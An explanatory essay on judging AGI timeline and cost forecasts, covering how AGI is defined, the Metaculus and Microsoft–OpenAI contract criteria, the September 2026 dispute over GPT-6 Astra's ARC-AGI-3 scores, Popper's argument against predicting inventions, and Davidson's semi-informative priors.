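# Judging AGI Timelines and Costs Before AGI Exists

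## What is being predicted, and why it cannot yet be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at human level or above. Researchers, forecasters and company executives have published many estimates of when it will arrive (called timelines) and what it will cost to build, as well as promises about the problems it will solve. Investors and governments already act on these claims. Very few of them have been tested in a way that could have proved them wrong, and some never will be.

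In January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay on planning under uncertainty, the philosopher Toby Ord quotes him as one of the most prominent supporters of very short timelines.

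Amodei's prediction would be hard to prove wrong. If the system he described doesn't exist by the end of 2027, he can point out that "most likely" left room for other years. Only an AGI built for less could contradict his estimate of "at least" tens of billions of dollars. He also didn't specify a test for being smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, or say who would judge it. A month later he made a firmer claim, that such systems would "almost certainly" arrive no later than 2030. Their absence at the end of that year would count heavily against this claim, but only if people could agree that none had arrived.

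### Dates, costs and promises

Amodei made claims about a date and a cost. Executives often add a claim about what the finished system will do for everyone. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence had drawn him to the field, because a machine that learns might find solutions that no person could. His examples included how people might get along better as a society. He qualified his claim with "maybe", but others are less careful. We will call this kind of claim a breakthrough promise, meaning a claim that AI that does not exist yet will solve a problem that nobody can solve today.

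Some of these claims cannot be checked yet only because the future has not happened. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has put his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045. Nobody can check that forecast now, but in 2045 anyone will be able to look at how much remote work people still do.

Waiting will not make a prediction about AGI checkable without an agreed test. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The system he meant was already on sale, yet people could not settle whether he was right.

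Other claims depend on a condition that may never be met. Examples are the claims that AGI will cure most cancers and that building it will cost a trillion dollars. If nobody ever builds AGI, neither claim will turn out true or false. Even if somebody seems to have built it, anyone who made a promise without a deadline can always reply that the system is not advanced enough yet.

A single claim can have more than one of these problems. A cost estimate for AGI cannot be checked until somebody builds a system and others agree that it is AGI. Waiting will resolve only the timing problem, not disagreement about what counts as AGI.

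### Which threshold?

Definitions of AGI differ in what a machine must be able to do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, uses nearly the same definition: a system that can do most economically valuable work, at or above human level, across a wide range of domains. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI tests, instead defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system trained at enormous expense on every common office task might meet the Charter's definition but fail ARC Prize's, because it could still take far longer than a new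 employee to learn an unfamiliar task.

In their large surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every" is much stricter than the "most" in the Charter's definition of AGI, so a date for HLMI is not a date for AGI in that sense, although newspapers and policy papers use the two interchangeably. The surveys also include questions about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could take over every occupation. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. This definition is based on consequences and does not specify how the machine works inside. Ord's examples of the threshold are AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable,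 or has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

The choice among these definitions can matter more than any evidence about AI. In the 2023 survey, the median date for HLMI was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. This gap is odd because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires deployment in the economy as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do the jobs, whether or not anyone had adopted them, so deployment can't fully explain the gap. Part of it probably comes from what each wording leads respondents to imagine. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition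 stays the same.

Both medians were earlier than in the 2022 survey, HLMI by 13 years and full automation by 48. Comparing one term in 2022 with the other in the later survey could produce very different trends. Agreeing on terms would not end the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

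Some commentators conclude from this that the word AGI is useless. Ord disagrees, with good reason. In the Forethought essay, he imagines hikers climbing towards a mountaintop hidden in cloud. They notice a haze, then they can see only ten metres, then nine, and nobody can name the step at which they entered the cloud. They were still right to plan for it from the valley and to rope themselves together. On this view, a vague threshold is useful to people while it is far away but hard to apply when they are close. Ord adds that it is already debatable whether AI has entered the cloud. If it has, the definition is hardest to apply now, when people most want to apply it.

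### What it means for a forecast to be right

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, so quoting a single year leaves out most of the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published such a distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then. His median, the date by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. If 2028 passes without such AI, journalists may call the forecast a failure, even though Kokotajlo considered that outcome much more likely than not.

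A single outcome seldom refutes a probability. People can instead check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen across many forecasts. When a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about thirty of them. If it rains on sixty, the service's probabilities are too low.

AGI will arrive at most once, so its arrival or absence provides little evidence about which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 30%. If AGI arrives by then, the first forecaster will have given it twice the probability the second did. That is as much evidence as one toss landing heads gives that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. If AGI does not arrive by 2030, the evidence favors the second forecaster by 70 to 40, which is weaker still. A track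 record on many smaller questions would be better evidence of whom to trust, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Before anyone can score a forecast, somebody must decide whether the predicted event happened. Forecasters call this resolution, and they call the written rules for it resolution criteria. Good criteria are set before the event and are clear enough that two people on opposing sides would reach the same verdict. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed criteria for AGI because he thought Elon Musk was being glib about it. Marcus (2022) drafted a $100,000 bet with five conditions, at least three of which a system would have to meet to count as AGI. The threshold of three is arbitrary, but a bettor who agrees to it can lose, which is not true of someone betting on Amodei's sentence.

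### The Metaculus question

The best-known attempt to write such rules is on Metaculus, a website whose members enter probability distributions that the site then combines. One of its questions asks when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system has to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
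- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with some common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play.

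The system must also be unified, which rules out four specialised programs bundled together. It should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. None of the listed tasks resembles holding down a job, so this threshold is far below HLMI.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved later, which a reader of AI news might not expect. The members' median was once 18 October 2025, according to a play-money market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of 12 November 2027, from 1,516 forecasters. By 26 July 2026, the median was 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters, according to the site's list of AGI questions. The expected date had moved back by about nine months in roughly eight months.

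The forecasters' median moved later, but by less than the passage of time alone would imply, so the move does not suggest that they thought AI had slowed down. In November 2025 they together placed a quarter of their probability before 12 December 2025, and that date passed with the question still open. Removing that quarter and rescaling the rest puts the new median where the old distribution had reached 62.5%. That point was between the old median and the old upper quartile of June 2032, probably in 2029 or early 2030. The smaller actual shift suggests, if anything, that news about AI led forecasters to expect earlier dates. This estimate is rough because the group changed between the two readings and some members leave old forecasts unchanged for years.

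Nobody had met the criteria, but school mathematics was probably not the obstacle, since AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's reported score of 97.6% for its latest model on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers the Turing test the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one, with judges who look for the machine's weak spots. A bettor on the play-money market thought the obstacles were the video game and the demand for a unified system. Someone must also be willing to stage the Turing test and the video game trial, and an AI company has little to gain from recruiting hostile judges or limiting a model to 100 hours of play on an old Atari game. The criteria and the passing of time therefore explain the later median better than slow progress does. However,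 a median doesn't show forecasters' reasons, and some may have lost confidence in AI.

### A contract that turned on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had more at stake than the members of a forecasting site, because for years their partnership contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive versions. At first the only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's Charter, and a lawyer could dispute nearly every word of it. For example, it didn't specify whether "most" work meant most hours or most wages, or who would measure "outperform".

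In December 2024, The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is an improvement because accountants can measure profits. But a company could earn that much from a narrow product that everybody needs, or give away a fully general system and earn nothing. And because the systems only have to be able to generate the profits, somebody must judge what a system could earn before it has earned it.

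The next version, which Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, replaced the number with an independent expert panel that would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 whether AGI came or not. The announcement did not identify the experts or the test they would apply.

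In February 2026 the two companies stated jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the deal again. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement contains no reference to AGI or a panel. Willison took this to mean that the clause was dead, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, described the phrase as an apparent reference to the clause. Microsoft did not say so outright. It gave predictability as one benefit of the change, and the companies had other reasons to loosen their ties, so the trouble with the definition may not have been decisive. Still, with billions of dollars at stake, the companies tried a profit figure and then a panel before tying the payments to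 a calendar year.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days people were arguing publicly over the lack of a test for AGI. R&D World reported that Brockman had told an interviewer in the spring that he was "70 to 80% there". At the launch he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they pressed him, according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", said he personally thought Astra qualified, and left readers to decide. He told Stratechery that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. OpenAI's founders, he said, had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more guarded. A few days before the launch he described AGI as, at best,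 "a very poorly defined term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

In a post on 6 September, Huang said without hedging that AGI had arrived, credited Astra, and promised that 400,000 more Nvidia processors would come online next. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and stood to earn revenue from those processors. This financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to want his evidence, which had changed since the spring. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, but by a modest standard: an AI agent might create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. TechSpot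 noted that he cited the popularity of AI agents in March and Astra in September.

Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes this reply and criticises Marcus's own use of definitions. He had helped write one definition of AGI, then judged Astra by another, a list of ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester's analysts regard several of the ten as closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and they accuse Marcus and others of moving the goalposts. The charge is partly fair. Marcus wrote the ten tasks before Astra existed, so he did not invent them to exclude it. But he has also proposed thresholds of three conditions out of five and eight tasks out of ten, and a critic with several definitions can always apply the strictest, just as Huang can choose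 a loose one.

Much of the argument came to depend on one test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so that it has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of only 0.43% and 0.18% for the leading models. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on its launch page.

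ARC Prize also published that figure, along with a score of 62.7% for the same model on a different harness. A harness is the software that determines what tools a model has and what information carries over from one request to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface and carries over only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use memory features its maker designed, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. These features affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

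There is a case for each figure. A human player remembers her reasoning from one move to the next, so it may seem unreasonable to prevent a machine from doing the same, and the adapter relies on features that any developer can use. But comparing companies requires the same conditions for all, and careless comparisons spread quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, still an enormous jump. The same article reports that a harness from Nvidia took a rival model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level. Such scores measure a model and its harness together, so it is unclear exactly what someone who says "this is AGI" is referring to.

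ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI on either figure. When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. It believes, however, that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 on the Standard harness. On this view, solving the test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, and Astra, at 62.7%, had not yet solved it. Before the launch, the test's designers expected that people would continue to need fewer moves than machines to solve a game, but on the adapter Astra needed fewer than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

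## Whether an invention can be predicted before it exists

The argument over Astra was about a machine that people could already test. Most AGI forecasters wrote before any such machine existed, and some philosophers have argued that nobody can predict an invention at that stage. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws that scholars could use to predict the future. Marxism was one of his main examples.

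### Popper and the wheel

Popper set the argument out in five steps:

1. What people come to know has a strong influence on the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that makes predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a science, fails.

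According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper thought the body of his book showed only that historicism was a poor method, but that this later argument refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

The first premise is hard to deny, since antibiotics and nuclear weapons changed the twentieth century and both depended on discoveries. A commentator at Mises Wire calls the second premise the key step, and Popper supported it with a logical argument. If a physicist could work out today, by sound methods, a theory that her successors will discover in 2040, she would already have the theory, and its discovery would no longer lie in the future. Popper thought the same limit applied to a calculating machine set to predict its own results, because it could get them only by doing the calculation.

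His conclusion is narrower than the third step makes it sound. He accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and claimed only that nobody can predict historical developments to the extent that new knowledge influences them. That still seems to cover AGI, if building it requires a new discovery.

Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires having the concept. He illustrated this with an example he credited to Popper, whose lectures he had attended as a student, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. In the Stone Age, someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. After describing the rim, spokes and hub, the first person realises that nobody will invent the wheel,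 because he has just done so. MacIntyre was arguing against social scientists who claimed to have found laws of society. Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces his wider critique of the human sciences over several decades.

### What the argument leaves open

The story works because a description of a wheel is nearly a set of instructions for making one. Many other inventions can be described by people who don't know how to make them. In 1850 anyone could describe a heavier-than-air machine that would fly a person across a field under its own power, but nobody knew how to build one. The definitions of AGI in the previous section are similar. They specify what the system must be able to do and leave out how it works, so a forecaster can state her prediction without having made the invention. If an idea is missing, however, she cannot describe it and work out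 from its content how long people will take to find it.

A forecaster who cannot predict a particular discovery may still be able to estimate how often such discoveries occur, just as an insurer can estimate roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, cites a study by the research group AI Impacts of how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open. An unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research, a figure that could be calculated without knowing any of the missing proofs.

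Popper's argument also doesn't apply to an advance that needs no new idea. When President Kennedy promised in 1961 to put a man on the Moon within the decade, the engineering was enormously difficult, but the physics was centuries old and rockets already existed. Davidson's example of a predictable advance, the number of transistors on a chip, is slightly different. That number rose at a fairly steady rate for decades and was predictable, even though chip makers needed new ideas to keep the trend going and nobody in 1965 could have described most of them.

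### Does AGI need a new idea?

Some people think that AGI mostly requires doing more of what companies already do. One hypothesis Davidson considers is that the computing power used to train the largest systems drives progress. If that is right, the obstacles are money, chips and electricity. Some recent evidence fits this view. For example, the memory features that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 look more like engineering than discovery.

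But AGI may depend on several separate breakthroughs. Davidson suggests they might be good exploration, planning at several levels, memory, and learning from few examples. The field has needed new ideas before. Today's language models are built on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that a forecaster in 1990 could not have described. ARC Prize's definition of AGI seems the most likely to require something new, because it demands that a system learn as efficiently as humans do. A company could more plausibly meet OpenAI's definition by training a system on one kind of work after another.

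Popper's argument also applies to this dispute. To be certain that no idea is missing, someone would need a complete recipe for AGI, and only a working system would convincingly prove the recipe complete. A forecaster therefore has to give some probability both to an idea being missing and to none being missing. The forecaster can still estimate a date, but with wide uncertainty.

### Rutherford and Wright

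People who distrust expert pessimism about technology often cite Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms, and he was right that this was a hopeless way to produce energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon after thought of the chain reaction. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the process would sustain itself. Szilard knew of no such element, and chemists in Berlin first split uranium at the end of 1938. A reactor in Chicago ran in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

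Rutherford's mistake fits Popper's account well, because Rutherford lacked the idea that would prove him wrong. But Szilard's case shows the limits of that account, because years before anyone found the missing element, he could say what it had to do.

Wilbur Wright misjudged how soon his own work would succeed. In a 1908 speech, he admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Their gliders that summer had produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables. The brothers built a wind tunnel, made their own measurements, and flew a powered machine in December 1903.

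These cases show that a leading expert can be badly wrong about something close at hand, but not how often this happens. Writers repeat them because atomic power and aeroplanes arrived. If atomic power hadn't, Rutherford would have been right and nobody would quote his remark. Cases that point the other way are just as easy to find. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies a grid.

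To learn from history how often predictions come true, someone would have to list predictions without regard to how they turned out, then count the successes. Davidson proposes collecting predictions from about 1850 to 1920 that seemed wildly ambitious at the time and checking what share came true. He left this study for future work.

### Laplace's rule

A forecaster can also start from how long people have already tried and failed to invent something. The method comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset. The probability of another sunrise is then (N+1)/(N+2), which is four fifths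 after three sunrises and very close to 1 after ten thousand.

For AGI, the repeated event is a year of research that fails to produce it. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2020, the field had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of success the following year. By multiplying the yearly chances of failure, Davidson calculated a probability of about 20% that AGI would arrive by 2036.

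He thought this figure was much too high, because the rule gives the first trial an even chance of success. Someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

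Davidson's remedy was to replace the even chance with a smaller one. Let the chance of success in the first trial be 1/K. Laplace's rule is the case where K is 2. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

1/(K + n).

The chance of failing in that trial is therefore (K+n−1)/(K+n), the chance of then failing in the one after is (K+n)/(K+n+1), and so on. When we multiply m of these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. What remains is the chance of m further failures, so the chance of at least one success within m trials is

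1 − (K + n − 1)/(K + n + m − 1).

The chance of success within the first K−1 trials is exactly one half, so choosing K = 300 with yearly trials amounts to guessing in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

The table applies the formula with n = 70, for the years 1957 to 2026, and m = 10, for the decade to 2036. It counts 2026 as a failure, which Huang would dispute.

| K | Even chance of success within | Chance in the first ten years, as seen from 1956 | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
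|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 91% | 12% |
| 50 | 49 years | 17% | 8% |
| 300 | 299 years | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1000 | 999 years | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The same history of failure gives answers that differ by a factor of thirteen, depending only on K. Seventy failures greatly surprise someone who began with K = 2, while someone who began with K = 1000 expected them and hardly changes his estimate.

This matters for the common sceptical argument that AGI will not come soon because people have tried to build it for decades without success. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, replies that a few decades is a short time. After thousands of years of work, another decade would add little to the total effort, but the field is young enough that the coming decades could contain a large share of all the work ever done on it. Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published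 Davidson's report, so he is not an independent judge of it, but the arithmetic supports him on this point. A sceptic who gives AGI less than a 1% chance in the next decade cannot justify that figure by the seventy years of failure alone. He must also have thought that AGI looked extraordinarily hard in 1956, and he should explain why.

Davidson also varied how much each failure lowers the estimate. In his general version, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(K + n/v), where v is the number of what he calls virtual successes. The formulas above set v to 1. At v = 0.5, each failure counts double. He chose v by asking which revisions seemed sensible. At v = 0.1, someone who started at 1 in 100 would drop to 1 in 600 after fifty failures, which he found too large a change. At v = 10, a hundred failures would lower the same estimate only to 1 in 110, which he found too small. Moving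 v from 0.5 to 1 made little difference. With K = 300, it raised his probability of AGI by 2036 from 3.6% to 4.2%.

The starting date mattered little for the same reason. The count could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since the first farms. Davidson gave ancient years less weight because technology changed slowly then, and found that all the time before 1956 was worth between 139 and 220 modern years. With K = 300, adding those years lowered the estimate from 4.2% to about 3%.

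### How Davidson chose K

Davidson asked what someone isolated since 1956 should believe if they learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He defined AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition is close to the surveys' HLMI and much stricter than the Charter's.

To choose K for this person he used reference classes, sets of past cases from which to take a rate. He considered four.

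The reference class he found most informative was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He listed 11 such efforts that had succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. After adjusting for having picked successes, he cautiously estimated a 25% chance of success within 100 years, or K = 300. An optimistic estimate, a 50% chance within 50 years, gave K of about 50. He thought it unreasonable to put K above 3000.

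He then looked at technologies that transform work and society. He assumed that history contained two of these and that they become more likely when technology advances faster, which gave a chance of less than 1 in 130 per year that another would appear. AGI is only one possible technology of this kind, so this was an upper limit on its chance.

Davidson used another class to check the method. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform the world. If the method gave each of them a high chance, it would predict many transformations in the next decade, which nobody expects. Davidson concluded that the first-trial chance should be below 1 in 100. His last class, the mathematical conjectures, gave a chance of 1 in 170.

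None of this gives a precise answer. The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson considered them the least relevant, since proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The class he trusted most was based on a short list he had compiled himself. He chose a range of 100 to 1000 for K, with 300 as his central value, and called all the arguments fairly weak. He thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

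### Counting researchers or computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort. In 1960 the whole field was a few dozen people, and a year of their work surely had less chance of producing AGI than a year of work today. Davidson therefore also used two other kinds of trial.

In the first, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. Each doubling of that total therefore counts equally, whether from ten researcher-years to twenty or from ten thousand to twenty thousand. He set the first-trial chance so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. But the number of published AI papers had risen by about 11% a year for two decades, so each calendar year contained more trials than it would in a field growing at the average rate. This raised his estimate of the chance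 of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

In the second, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to train a single system. To set the chance for each trial, Davidson had to convert between research and computing, and he based the conversion on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. In that analysis, better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Davidson estimated that total research effort had doubled once in that period, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing.

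He also had to guess how much companies would spend on the largest training run before 2036. His conservative assumption was $100 million, and his aggressive one was $100 billion. On the aggressive assumption, and with chips a hundred times cheaper per calculation, the computation used in the largest run would grow about two-million-fold in sixteen years. That would fit many trials into a short period, which, together with some weight on a later starting date, brought his central estimate for this method to 15%. In 2023, Sam Altman said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, already above the conservative assumption for 2036.

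Faster spending raises the forecast, but it also adds failed trials, which lower it. If a trial is an increase in computing power, there have been a great many trials since 2020, and all of them failed unless Astra counts as AGI. Anyone who uses this method to argue that AGI is near must also accept the larger penalty for those failures.

Davidson combined the methods by giving 30% weight each to years, researchers and computing, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted these weights according to how well each had predicted that AGI would not exist by 2020. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and Karnofsky's summary also gives about 13% by 2060. Inputs that Davidson considered reasonable gave probabilities from 1% to 18% for 2036.

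The 8% figure is out of date for anyone who thinks AGI has not arrived. Davidson also calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 if there was still none by 2025, and got 4.6%. The chance is lower because five of the sixteen years would have passed, and the versions of the model that predicted AGI soonest would have less weight.

### Objections to the model

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the report, describes the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials. These are independent attempts with the same chance of success, like repeated tosses of a biased coin. Research doesn't work like that, because each year builds on the last. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the prior "useless", arguing that there was no clear-cut first trial and that, even if there had been one, we could learn nothing about later trials from its chance of success.

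Davidson accepted that the assumption was unrealistic and tested how much it mattered. He simulated a version in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of AGI started much lower, which is reasonable because nobody could have built AGI in 1957. After about fifty years, however, it was within a factor of two of the simple model's, provided both versions gave the same chance of success in the first century. This happens because someone who knows only that AGI is unfinished cannot tell whether ten steps remain or one. The simulation is a fair answer to the complaint about independent trials, but it answers the complaint about the first trial less well, because K is still a guess about how hard the problem looked in 1956.

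The estimated chance of success falls if several breakthroughs are believed to be missing. Davidson worked through an example with Laplace's generous K = 2, in which researchers had sought each breakthrough for 64 years without success. The chance of finishing by 2036 was 20% with one breakthrough missing, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three. So the dispute over whether AGI needs new ideas can matter as much as the choice of K. These figures assume that the breakthroughs are independent, which is doubtful, because a method that gave machines good memory might well help them plan.

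### The reference-class problem

AGI belongs to many classes at once. It is a goal of a scientific field, a hard problem in computer science, a way of automating work, and, to some people, the latest of many promised miracles. Each class has its own rate of success, and we cannot choose among them using statistics alone. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It arises for ordinary events too, but an insurer can use accident records to check which way of grouping drivers best predicts accidents. No such records exist for AGI, so nobody can check which class best predicts it.

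Estimates also vary widely within a single class. Davidson's favourite class gave him values of K from 50 to 3000. In the formula above, a K of 50 gives about an 8% chance of AGI in the next ten years, and a K of 3000 gives about 0.3%.

One reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that the same prior should work for other technologies in the same classes, such as treatments that extend life faster than people age, mind reading, or accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. This is a useful test of consistency, because a person who accepts 8% for AGI but rejects the same figure for mind reading must have some further reason, and that reason probably affects their estimate more than the reference class does. Davidson replied to similar objections that the inputs should differ, with a larger K for a goal that few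 serious researchers pursue and more weight on impossibility for one that may be impossible.

Another comment on the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* reasoned from a class of people instead of a class of inventions. The commenter argued that interest in AI timelines grows as AGI approaches, so a random person thinking about the question probably lives near the end of the period. If the number of such people grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling period. But a researcher in 1970, when interest was also growing fast, could have made the same argument and would have been wrong. The argument is right for most of the people who ever make it only if the growth continues until AGI arrives, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

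### Adding evidence from actual systems

Someone isolated since 1956 would not know that computers can hold a conversation. Davidson left such evidence out on purpose so that people could see what follows without it, and he expected them to adjust the result afterwards.

The standard way to adjust these probabilities is Bayes' rule. A forecaster estimates how much more likely the evidence would be if AGI were coming within ten years than if it were not, and multiplies her odds by that number. Suppose, for illustration, that she judges the abilities of current systems to be ten times as likely in the first case. With K = 300, her probability for the decade to 2036 rises from 2.6% to 21%. With K = 1000 it rises from 0.9% to 9%, and with K = 2 from 12% to 58%. The evidence raises all three estimates substantially, but forecasters who began far apart still end far apart. If the evidence were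 a hundred times as likely, a forecaster who began at 0.9% would reach 48%.

It is hard to justify a particular estimate. Davidson thought in 2021 that the estimated chance of AGI in the next few years should be lower because no machine was close to running a company or doing scientific research. How much lower depended on the gap between existing systems and AGI, the speed of progress and whether that speed would last. People now argue over whether Astra has already crossed the AGI threshold, so the gap is a weaker reason for doubt than it was. But companies work hard to do well on well-known tests, so a leap on one of them may be nearly as likely if AGI is decades away as if it is close.

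He expected some other evidence to raise the estimate, including expert surveys and his colleague Ajeya Cotra's model of how much computing power AGI might need. Economic history could raise or lower it. Income per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate for 150 years, which counts against a sudden transformation, but models fitted to much longer stretches of history often predict that growth will speed up this century.

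Forecasters also risk counting the same thing twice. If a forecaster has already raised her estimate because companies are using more computing power, she cannot treat every better test score as new evidence, since the extra computing power produced part of the improvement.

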